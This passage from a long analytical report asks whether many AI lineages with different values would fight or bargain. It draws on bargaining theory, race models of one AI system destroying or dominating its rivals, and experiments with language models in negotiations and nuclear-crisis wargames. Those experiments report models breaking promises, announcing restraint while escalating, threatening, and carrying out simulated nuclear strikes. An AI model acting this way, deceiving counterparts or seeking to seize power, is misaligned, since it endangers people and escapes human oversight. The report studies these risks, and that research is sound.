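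On 20 boards, both players could reach the goal alone, and on another 20 they had to help each other. On the other 40, only the stronger player could finish alone. The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves but were free to break these promises. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself.

Without contracts, the players earned 77 percent of the highest possible joint score, and both reached the goal in 60 percent of games. They failed to keep about a third of their promises. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku to 94 percent for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

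The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game. In the first, software recorded which squares each player would pay for and made the payments automatically. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and another AI model judged whether it covered each move. The third let players promise each other part of the reward they would get for finishing the game.

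The contracts that software carried out worked best, raising the joint score to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where the players needed each other, both finished 79 percent of the time with these contracts, 61 percent without a contract, and 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language, so a vague agreement can be worse than none. The two kinds of trading contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the ordinary-language kind made fewer additional trades, apparently because they wrongly thought the contract was enough.

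On the unequal boards, software contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so a strong lineage has little reason to sign one. Contracts to share rewards were often lopsided, and on 39 percent of the unequal boards they promised something to only one player. Under these contracts, a stronger player who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

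The study is a limited guide to bargaining between lineages because each model played only against its own copy, and most played each board once under each arrangement. The game software also enforced the contracts, and any player who couldn't make a promised payment scored zero. The results are therefore about how well agents write and use binding agreements, whereas rival lineages would first have to make their agreements binding.

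### What each tool leaves unsolved

The tools address different causes of conflict, and the table assumes that each works as intended.

| Tool | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Broken promises, and hidden information if disclosure is conditional | Disagreement over which deal to choose |
| Safe Pareto improvements, including renegotiation programs | The damage from clashing demands | The clash itself, and any incentive to demand more |
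| Surrogate goals | The harm from executed threats | Resources lost to threats that succeed, and fights over resources both sides want |
| Enforced contracts | Promises that one side would later want to break | Unequal terms, and the need for something to enforce them |

Any binding agreement is hard to keep in force when power shifts. In Powell's example, A would not attack if it could be sure of getting 0.6 of the prize after B had become stronger. A program could guarantee that share only if B's later systems could neither alter nor ignore the program. If B expected to become strong enough to seize the computers running it, A would be no safer than before.

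Spite can remove the incentive to limit a fight. When there are only two lineages and each is rewarded for relative success, each subtracts its rival's whole payoff from its own. A war that leaves both with nothing is then worth 0 to each, and so is a limited fight that leaves both with 30 units. With five lineages, each would subtract only a quarter of its rival's payoff, so it would value the limited fight at 22.5 and prefer it to the war.

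Safe Pareto improvements also protect only the parties whose interests they take into account. Two lineages might agree to settle their clashes in a way that spares both their data centres but ruins land where people live. The lineages would be better off than in an all-out war, but the people might not be.

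## Can many lineages keep the peace without a common enforcer?

In the contract experiments, the game's software enforced agreements, but rival lineages would have no enforcer unless they built one or a lineage grew strong enough to enforce agreements itself. They could instead rely on a balance of power, in which the others combine against any lineage that attacks or grows too strong. They could also create a limited common authority that bans attacks and threats but doesn't interfere with anyone's values. Or a single system could come to rule all the others.

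### A single ruler

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can defeat any internal or external challenge to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine.

A singleton would end wars between great powers, since there would be only one. It could also stop arms races and the kind of race through space that rewards Carlsmith's locusts. But if its values were wrong, nothing outside it could correct them. Bostrom points out that a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals or lose people to emigration, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and good enough surveillance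 might make its rule permanent.

A singleton could contain lineages with many different values, as a liberal democracy contains citizens who want different things. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that does little besides guarantee security, so its subjects hardly notice it. An authority with few powers would therefore still be a singleton if no lineage could overthrow it. The danger to the hedge depends on how much the top authority decides and whether it could later decide more.

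### Would more than one system survive?

A balance of power needs at least two powers, and the first very capable system might destroy its rivals before they could defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack. Its rival starts later, by a certain lag, and then needs time to build a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

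Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, the lag is 60 days and a defence takes 3 days. The rival would not be safe until day 63, but the leader strikes on day 6, so only one system survives. If an attack instead takes 30 days and the lag is 15, with a defence still taking 3, the rival is safe from day 18. That is 12 days before the attack is ready, so both systems survive.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model each one with a bell curve around its average. For the 30-day attack, they use standard deviations of 3 days for the attack, 3 for the lag and 1 for the defence. The rival's 12-day margin then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, and the leader wins only about 0.3 percent of the time. This result depends heavily on how well we can predict the times. If all three standard deviations were three times as large, the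 leader would win about 18 percent of the time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences, and less time than the lag, which would leave one winner. Their reasoning draws partly on cybersecurity. If a system has ten flaws and each side can find only one, at random, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding a flaw that the defender missed. If the defender can find and repair nine, that chance falls to 10 percent. Defence therefore improves with heavy investment, and automated tools that find and repair flaws could give it a head start. More developers should also shorten the lag.

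A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values sole rule at 100, living alongside its rival at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if its chance of success is above one in six. If the other lineages would punish a failed attack severely enough to reduce its value to 0, the leader would attack only if its chance were above one half. A leader with satiable values might value living alongside its rival at 95, and under the same punishment it would need a chance above 95 percent.

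More rivals also make an attack less attractive in the model. If the leader has an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating all nine rivals in a world of ten is about 13 percent. But the model lets a system attack either everyone or no one. A patient leader might instead defeat its rivals one at a time, unless the others came to the victim's aid. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that they would, because coalitions would form against any system close to dominating the rest.

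Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's capabilities, because a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to build a defence than to attack. Fearon's theory implies the opposite, since hidden strength is one of the main reasons bargaining fails. The views conflict because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems will not bargain. They argue that the weaker side has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. Secrecy therefore helps only if no deal is possible, and it could itself prevent a deal.

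Rivals might also preserve a balance by force. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states will stop a rival from building superintelligence alone by launching cyberattacks on its data centres or even striking its power supply. This would keep several value systems in power, but any of these attacks could start a larger war.

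### Do more great powers mean more war?

International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether a world with one, two or many great powers is the most peaceful. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best known, argued that small states are less likely to drag great powers into unwanted wars when there are two great powers than when there are several. In 1964 he called a world with two great powers stable, meaning both lasting and peaceful. He later decided that combining the two ideas had been a mistake and used "stable" only to mean lasting.

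In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, Wohlforth disputes the common view that having a single great power has no clear effect on the risk of great-power war. He argues in part that people care about their rank for its own sake, and that a clear leader leaves less doubt about who ranks where. He had argued in 1999 that a dominant United States would also discourage other states from fighting, because it could decide the outcome of any quarrel it joined.

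Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that a world with one great power has no great-power wars, but argues that it has other kinds of war. When there are two or more great powers, a small state in a dispute with one can often turn to another for help. If there is only one, the small state has nobody to turn to and may try to arm itself, which can lead the great power to attack it. If the great power instead withdraws from world affairs, the states below it may fight one another.

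Monteiro counted wars between states from 1816 onwards, using a standard dataset. The table counts one great-power year for each great power in each calendar year, so a year with eight great powers counts as eight. The last row shows the length of each period divided by its number of wars.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–89 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
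| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time between such wars | about 4 years | about 15 years | about 5.5 years |

The single great power spent far more of its time at war than earlier great powers did. But wars involving any great power began more often when there were several, and these wars included the two world wars. The period with two great powers had the least war on both measures, although nuclear weapons appeared just as it began and may be much of the reason. The last column describes one country over 22 years, which Monteiro considers too short a period to test the theory properly.

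We can learn little from these results about a singleton. The United States after 1990 could not control what every other state did abroad, and Monteiro's theory stops applying once one power can. The closest AI parallel is a world in which one lineage is much stronger than the rest but can't control them. A weak lineage with good values could then, like Monteiro's small states, have no powerful ally to protect it. Wohlforth's argument about rank may apply less well to AI systems, since they need not care about status unless their training rewarded them for beating others.

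### Cooperation without a ruler

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks how rivals could avoid an outcome that almost none of them would have chosen. The spread of farming may have been one such outcome. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent such outcomes, and that it is hard to see what else could. Someone who thinks each has an even chance of arising if the others don't should therefore put the chance that competition shapes the future at one in eight or more. Assadi doesn't give an estimate.

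Coordination is hardest between parties that want different things, for the reasons Fearon gave. Assadi discusses a few remedies, such as requiring each side to place a deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. In Powell's example, B would gain 0.3 of the prize by breaking the deal after growing stronger, so a deposit worth more than that would make breaking the deal unprofitable. But someone has to hold the deposit, and B must never become strong enough to seize it.

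The two sides could also build robots together to enforce their treaty, if each could be sure that the other had not sabotaged them. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, shows how hard sabotage could be to detect. The 2015 task was to write software to check that countries were dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program seemed to work properly but could accept an object that contained very little fissile material. Assadi also doubts that AI systems will easily read one another's code, since neural networks may be as hard for them to understand as brains are for us.

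People sometimes enforce rules among themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved to the next spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. No outside authority monitored them. Anyone who cheated would have had to take a spot from a particular neighbour, who had good reason to object.

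Mutual enforcement depends on the victim of cheating surviving to punish the cheater. A lineage that loses its data centres in a surprise attack can't punish anyone, so the others would have to do it, and each might prefer to leave the job to someone else. Mutual enforcement therefore works better against small violations, such as a broken trade agreement, than against an attack that destroys its victim.

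### When defence is much easier than attack

If lineages could easily defend themselves, they would need far less cooperation. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. Until sailors could reach the most remote islands, the people there could keep hunting and gathering without competition from farmers. Space might one day offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

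If technology eventually favoured defence, that would be very good for the hedge, because a lineage could keep its share whatever the others became. It would also remove most of the motive for conquest, and with it the reason to attack before a rival grows stronger. But Assadi notes that a lineage might have to give up a lot now to reach a position it could defend, and nobody knows whether technology will develop that way.

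Strong defences also protect lineages that make threats. If one lineage carried out a threat by creating suffering minds on its own computers, its defences would stop the lineage it threatened from rescuing them or retaliating, and would also keep out a common enforcer. A world where defence is easy could therefore have little war but many threats being carried out, at least until the lineages were too far apart to communicate.

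### A law against attacks and threats

A thin authority would have to detect violations before it could punish them. Attacks are usually visible, but the authority would have to inspect A's computers to find suffering minds on them. Even then, it might not be able to tell an extortionist from a lineage that runs suffering programs because they are cheaper. The law could ban such programs, which would be easier to enforce but would impose B's values on A. Or it could forbid anyone to demand payment for stopping them, but this would also outlaw an honest moral trade in which B pays A to switch to other programs.

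The enforcer also needs to be strong enough to enforce the law, but not so strong that whoever captures it can defeat everyone else. Suppose ten lineages have 10 units of strength each, and the stronger side always wins. An enforcer with 35 units could defeat any three lawbreakers. If one lineage captured it, that lineage would have 45 units, and the other nine could still defeat it with 90. If four captured it together, they would have 75 units against 60. With only two lineages of 50 units each, no size is safe, because an enforcer that could defeat one of them would let whoever captured it defeat the other. A large number of lineages therefore makes a common enforcer less dangerous. This assumes that the remaining lineages can combine in time, which they may fail to do if attack is much easier than defence.

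A hidden flaw like the one in the warhead software could let a lineage capture the enforcer without a fight. The enforcer could also do harm while obeying its members. Forethought warns that a majority might ban something that only a minority values, and a body that can inspect every computer would be well placed to enforce such a ban. The members could limit this danger by requiring unanimous agreement to extend the law, but that would also make flaws in the law hard to fix.

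In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is "not obvious" that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A lineage that expected to make threats but not to receive them might refuse to join, or leave when it saw an opportunity.

But threats are so harmful that their targets would gain by compensating lineages that give them up. In the earlier example, the threat to create suffering minds gained A an average of 0.25 units of energy and harmed B as much as losing 38.5 units. Both would be better off if B gave A 1 unit to accept the ban. However, this would reward A for being threatening and give other lineages a reason to look equally dangerous before they signed.

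Members could instead offer the same benefits to everyone who joins. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, so that outsiders gain by adopting it once it has enough followers. Suppose A can make the same threat against each of nine other lineages, for an average gain of 2.25 units in total. Followers offer one another, but not outsiders, trade terms worth an extra 0.5 units to each party. A gains by giving up its threats and joining only if at least five of the others already follow the code, because trading with five followers is worth an extra 2.5 units. Once the code had five followers, every lineage in A's position would want to join, and there would be no central body for anyone to capture.

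This seems to be the best reply to Moorhouse and MacAskill, but Bostrom's code works only if its followers can detect and punish violations without using too many resources. A lineage that needs little from others, or is much stronger than all of them, might still do better outside the code. And a code that can make outsiders accept a ban on threats could also make them accept a rule about how to live, which would narrow the range of values that the hedge is supposed to protect.

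The strongest lineage would be easier to persuade before it knew it would be the strongest, so the lineages would probably have to agree early. Clifton's methods for inspecting a rival may not exist by then, and the first members might have to rely on cruder checks, such as visits to data centres. Such checks would reveal preparations for a large attack more easily than a plan to make threats.

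## How do today's AI systems behave when their aims conflict?

An agreement to give up threats works only if its members keep their promises and sometimes back down. Researchers have tested whether current language models do either, usually by giving two models opposing goals in a prompt and letting them negotiate or fight in a simulation. Because the prompt assigns the goals, these experiments mostly show how a model pursues a conflict that someone else has set up.

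### A simulated nuclear crisis

The results of the first wargames with language models looked worrying. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, describes two studies from 2024. In one, several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. In the other, models were more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

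Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each player also announced what it intended to do, but could do something else. The rival saw the announcement only afterwards, alongside the actual move. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated further, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the player who had the accident knew it was one.

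Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table shows the results of the 18 games between different models.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

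Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. With a deadline, it went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike in every game. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, when Gemini expected it to keep fighting with conventional forces. An accident turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never did.

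A deadline could have this effect because fear of later punishment restrains players only while they expect to keep playing. Gemini likewise stopped cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments when matches were very short. But the crises with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, that defeat would destroy the regime. Payne thinks the deadline was the main cause but acknowledges that the design can't fully separate its effect from the story's.

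The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the range, where nuclear threats and limited strikes begin, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of earlier turns, but they didn't adapt to it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and sometimes went further at both low and high levels. This fits Fearon's theory, in which announcements reveal little when both sides have reason to bluff and lose nothing by doing so.

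Rivals seldom backed down after threats either. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival scaled back on the next turn after 27 percent of them and held steady or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them. Rivals backed off even less often after a nuclear strike, in 18 percent of cases by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another. To know whether the threats had any effect, we would need to know how often rivals scaled back when nobody had threatened them.

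A threat can be rational even if it usually fails. With a 27 percent success rate, A's earlier threat to create suffering minds would still be worth making, even though A would end up carrying it out almost three times out of four.

Eight of the 30 available actions conceded something, beginning with symbolic gestures and a proposed ceasefire, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model chose, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 percent of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they never offered terms.

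The rules of the game explain some of this. A player that proposed a ceasefire lost ground if its rival kept advancing, and it had no way to bind the rival to the terms. One prompt said that backing down would make allies defect, and another that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Most importantly, territory decided the winner no matter how much the war had destroyed, unless both sides launched everything at once. Because the scoring mostly left out the losses from fighting, a deal could save little. The game is therefore a better test of how readily models escalate than of whether they can make peace. But the scoring can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 kept holding back in the games without deadlines even though it lost them all.

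### Nuclear choices without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gives a calmer picture. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used, on 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked each model each version of each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all topics.

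Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

This looks very different from Payne's result that 95 percent of games included at least one nuclear strike or something more severe, but Payne's figure is per game and the benchmark's is per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include one. This difference in counting could explain about half the gap, and Payne's rules and prompts may account for much of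 the rest.

The two studies agree that models threaten far more readily than they strike, and that pressure can make them more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a large nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or strikes about 4 percentage points more often and DeepSeek's model about 8 points more often, while most of the others barely changed. The country the models advised had a larger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

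The benchmark also gives reason to distrust small experiments. When a model was asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single choice can change every later turn of a game, so two models that replayed one of Payne's crises might well reach a different ending.

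Models may also be more willing to make deals than their choices from a fixed list of options suggest. When questions about arms control let them only cooperate or refuse, two models refused about 70 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. The bargaining tools in the previous sections depend on conditional offers, and neither Payne's list of actions nor the original benchmark gave models much opportunity to make them.

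### Playing against a copy

If lineages with different values are more likely to fight than copies of one system, games between different models should go worse than games between copies. Payne ran three games in which a model played a copy of itself, but they don't settle this. Claude's copies reached nuclear-level actions on turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Gemini's copies reached them on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. GPT-5.2's copies played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

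Payne suggests that Claude's game against itself went faster because each copy believed the other's threats and pressed on with confidence. But GPT-5.2's copies also believed each other, and they stayed peaceful. The three games aren't comparable because their scenarios differed. GPT-5.2's was about keeping allies, Claude's was about a shift in power, and only Gemini's had a deadline. In the crisis about allies, GPT-5.2 against Claude ended in nuclear strikes after 19 turns, so GPT-5.2's game against itself might have been peaceful because copies get along, or only because Claude wasn't playing. The quick knockout in Claude's game against itself could also be chance, since a single game could end that way even if only one in five did.

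*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Two agents share a stock of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need certain amounts. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both place their orders simultaneously. If the orders add up to more than the stock, both get nothing, much like the lineages that each demand 60 percent. The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

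The researchers varied how much the two sets of projects conflicted. In the table, "high conflict" means the best joint plan earns half of what the agents could earn in total if each had all the stock. "No conflict" means both agents can get everything they want. The joint score is the agents' combined reward as a share of the best possible.

| Pair | Rounds with clashing orders, high conflict | Joint score, high conflict | Joint score, no conflict |
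|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with its copy | 23% | 68% | 94% |
| Claude with its copy | 30% | 64% | 91% |
| Qwen with its copy | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Claude and GPT-5 mini | 11% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen | 17% | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen and Claude | 29% | 64% | 85% |

When their projects conflicted most, mixed pairs of models did at least as well as either model did with a copy of itself. Their advantage came from avoiding clashes, since on average they found the best joint plan slightly less often than pairs of copies did. One possible reason is that two copies tend to reason alike and so try to take the same resources, much as two agents with the same estimate of each other both demanded 60 percent. When the projects didn't conflict, a weak partner usually lowered a stronger one's results.

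The section on why capable agents fight raised the worry that differences in method that help lineages fail independently might also stop them from understanding each other. Among these three models, the differences did no visible harm, which is mildly reassuring. But the models all negotiated in ordinary language, which they had learned from similar text. And the conflict came from the projects the researchers assigned, so two copies of the same model had aims as opposed as those of two different models.

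These comparisons also don't show whether models favour their own kind. Two copies might cooperate well just because they play alike. Testing for favouritism would require keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only what the model believes about the partner's identity. Willis and colleagues mixed three companies' models in one population, but they were studying whether selfish or public-spirited instructions spread. If copies did favour one another, a lineage would act more like a bloc, and large lineages would be a greater threat to small ones.

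### Promises made in conversation

Non-binding talk helped the agents in Yao and colleagues' resource game a great deal. When their projects conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63 percent of the best joint score, compared with 18 percent for pairs that could not. Announcements were much less useful in Payne's crisis game. Bargaining theory suggests this is because one side's loss of territory was the other's gain, which gave the players less reason to be honest about their plans. In the resource game, both agents lost everything if their orders clashed.

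Even so, agents often broke their agreements. Yao and colleagues had another language model read all the transcripts, and it found an abandoned agreement in 17 percent of all rounds and in 42 percent of rounds where the orders clashed. In some cases, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new plan as if the conversation had never happened. In others, the agent noticed a plan that would earn it more and switched. These labels are rough, since they matched human readers' labels only moderately well on a sample of 40 rounds.

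Yao and colleagues think the agents mostly lost track of their promises, though they acknowledge they haven't distinguished this from deliberate cheating. The difference may matter little to a rival, because an agent that punishes broken promises would also punish a forgetful partner. Stastny and colleagues' agents similarly punished partners that were only following a different idea of fairness.

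The researchers also showed one mixed pair all of each other's projects before the conversation. Clashes fell from 12 to 8 percent of rounds, but abandoned agreements hardly changed, from 15 to 14 percent. This resembles Powell's objection to blaming all wars on hidden information. Better knowledge can prevent some clashes, but it doesn't make either side keep a deal. Contracts that software carries out, like those in Wyse and colleagues' experiment, address that problem more directly.

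### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator that knows its rival's priorities should be able to give up what matters little to itself and ask for what matters most in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of a Qwen model bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side received random priorities, and in some negotiations one or both sides also received a ranked list of what the other wanted. Each arrangement had 100 negotiations.

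The score in the table is 0 if an agent does no better than walking away and 1 if it gets its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The written reasoning shows that informed agents understood what their partners wanted, often early in the conversation. They then tended to offer it without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about the price.

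The researchers tried to fix this by making each agent write down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent among informed agents. Almost any contract within both sides' limits would have left both better off than no deal, so these were bargaining failures in this report's sense. The failure rates are unstable, though, since a second batch of negotiations in which neither side had a list or had to write a plan failed 5 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in the first.

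Extortion requires turning knowledge of what someone cares about into pressure, a skill these agents lacked. It would be unwise to assume that future agents will lack it too. The sellers may have conceded so much because developers train models to be helpful, and a company that wants a tougher negotiator can train one.

Models do better with simpler deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product would be. Liang and Xu compared the results with what two perfectly rational bargainers would do.

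The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and secured 95 percent of the available gains. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds of offers, while rational bargainers would need 1.25. If delay shrinks the gains, the extra rounds used up between 21 and 34 percent of the available gains, depending on how impatient the two sides were. So hidden information in this game mostly caused delay and seldom a breakdown. In Fearon's model, a side that asks for too much ends up at war, but a seller in this game can make another offer. Two lineages that can reject offers without losing much should therefore reach a deal far more often than two that must fight after the first refusal.

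The gains were shared unevenly. When models bargained with others from the same company, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Qwen. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27 percent when it sold to models from other companies, while Google's kept 48 percent. A capable lineage could therefore steadily fall behind in peaceful trade just because it tends to settle for less. If that lineage is the one with good values, the diversity hedge loses some of its worth.

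Weak models also made agreements that lost money for one of the parties. This happened in 19 percent of negotiations between the least capable models, and almost never with the strongest.

### Assigned aims and trained habits

Prompts shaped many of these results. Among the factors that Liang and Xu varied in their experiment, the level of patience set in each agent's instructions explained about 90 percent of the differences in how agents shared the gains. A lineage that inherits its aims from earlier versions would not change them whenever someone rewrote its instructions, so an experiment that assigns aims by prompt may not show how stubbornly a real lineage would pursue its aims.

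Some behaviour did seem to come from the models themselves. Payne had each model play both sides of the crisis, and the differences between models persisted whichever side they took. Even when GPT-5.2 escalated, it kept trying to limit the damage by aiming only at military targets. Payne suspects that this comes from training that rewards answers human raters like, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. If so, training gave the model a preference for restraint that it followed in most situations but abandoned when it faced certain defeat. Lineages may face such situations whenever power is about to shift, so a good record in calm conditions would be weak evidence of how one would behave in a crisis.

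Newer models have surpassed most of those in these studies and may not share their specific habits. It is also unclear how closely today's models resemble the lineages that the hedge calls for. In Yao and colleagues' game, models from all three companies sometimes settled on equal splits even when an unequal one would have been better for both sides. They probably share this habit because they learned from similar text, and a shared idea of fairness makes deals easier. If developers made lineages different enough to fail independently, those lineages could agree less easily than the models in these experiments did.

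## How much conflict would it take to cancel the hedge?

None of the experiments with current models gives a usable estimate of how likely AI lineages would be to fight, but we can still ask how likely conflict would have to be before a single system became the better choice.

### The break-even chance of conflict

Let a future run entirely on good values be worth 1, and a future with nothing good or bad in it, such as extinction, be worth 0. In the thought experiment of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a single ruling system has a 10 percent chance of good values. If it never fights anyone, and if bad values produce nothing of worth, it is worth 0.1 on average. In a large population of lineages, good values almost certainly hold about a tenth of the power. Call the value of that peaceful tenth v, and suppose there is a chance p of a conflict that leaves the future worth c. The population and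 the single system are equally good when

(1 − p)v + pc = 0.1.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(v − c) = v − 0.1, so the break-even chance of conflict is

p = (v − 0.1) / (v − c).

If value is linear in the share of power that good values hold, peacefully holding a tenth of power is worth 0.1. The break-even chance of conflict is then zero, so any risk of a conflict that makes things worse makes the single system the better choice. If value follows the square root of the share, a peaceful tenth is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, and the population is still the better choice when the risk of conflict is low enough. The table also includes a satiable view, for which 1 percent of all resources is enough, and an even average of the linear and square-root views.

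| How value depends on the share | Value of a peaceful tenth | Break-even chance if conflict leaves nothing (c = 0) | If conflict is worth −1 | If conflict is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of linear and square root | 0.21 | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| Square root | 0.32 | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| Satiable, 1 percent is enough | 1 | 90% | 45% | 8% |

A conflict worth −1 is as bad as the best future is good. Conflict could be much worse if lineages carried out threats to create suffering, because some moral views weigh suffering very heavily. In one illustration, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the worst feasible future at −1 on two moral views and at −10,000 on a third. With the square-root curve and a conflict worth −10,000, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 46,000.

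Many wars would do far less damage. Suppose a war used up 30 percent of all resources, as in the energy example, and good values kept a tenth of what was left. On the square-root curve, the result is worth √0.07, or about 0.26, so the hedge would beat the single system even if such a war were certain. A war that one lineage wins outright would still give good values roughly the same one-in-ten chance as a single system, minus whatever the war destroyed. A low probability of conflict can cancel the hedge only if the conflict's outcome would be worse than one with no value at all.

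The comparison also favors the single system by assuming that it takes power without a fight. Suppose the struggle to establish it has a 5 percent chance of causing a conflict worth −1. The single system is then worth 0.045 on average, and the break-even chance for the square-root curve rises from 16 to about 21 percent. For linear values, the comparison then depends only on which path carries the greater risk of an equally bad conflict.

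### What could bend the curve?

The square root is only a convenient example of diminishing returns, and whether any such curve is right is a moral question. If value is instead linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than the certainty of a happy civilisation confined to our solar system, a conclusion many people find fanatical.

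Forethought accepts that this is a reason to think value has an upper limit, but doubts that a limit helps much. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny, because the universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a very short stretch, so the view is linear in practice. The limit therefore matters in practice only if it applies just to the difference that humanity makes. But on such a view, one gamble can rank above another even though the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

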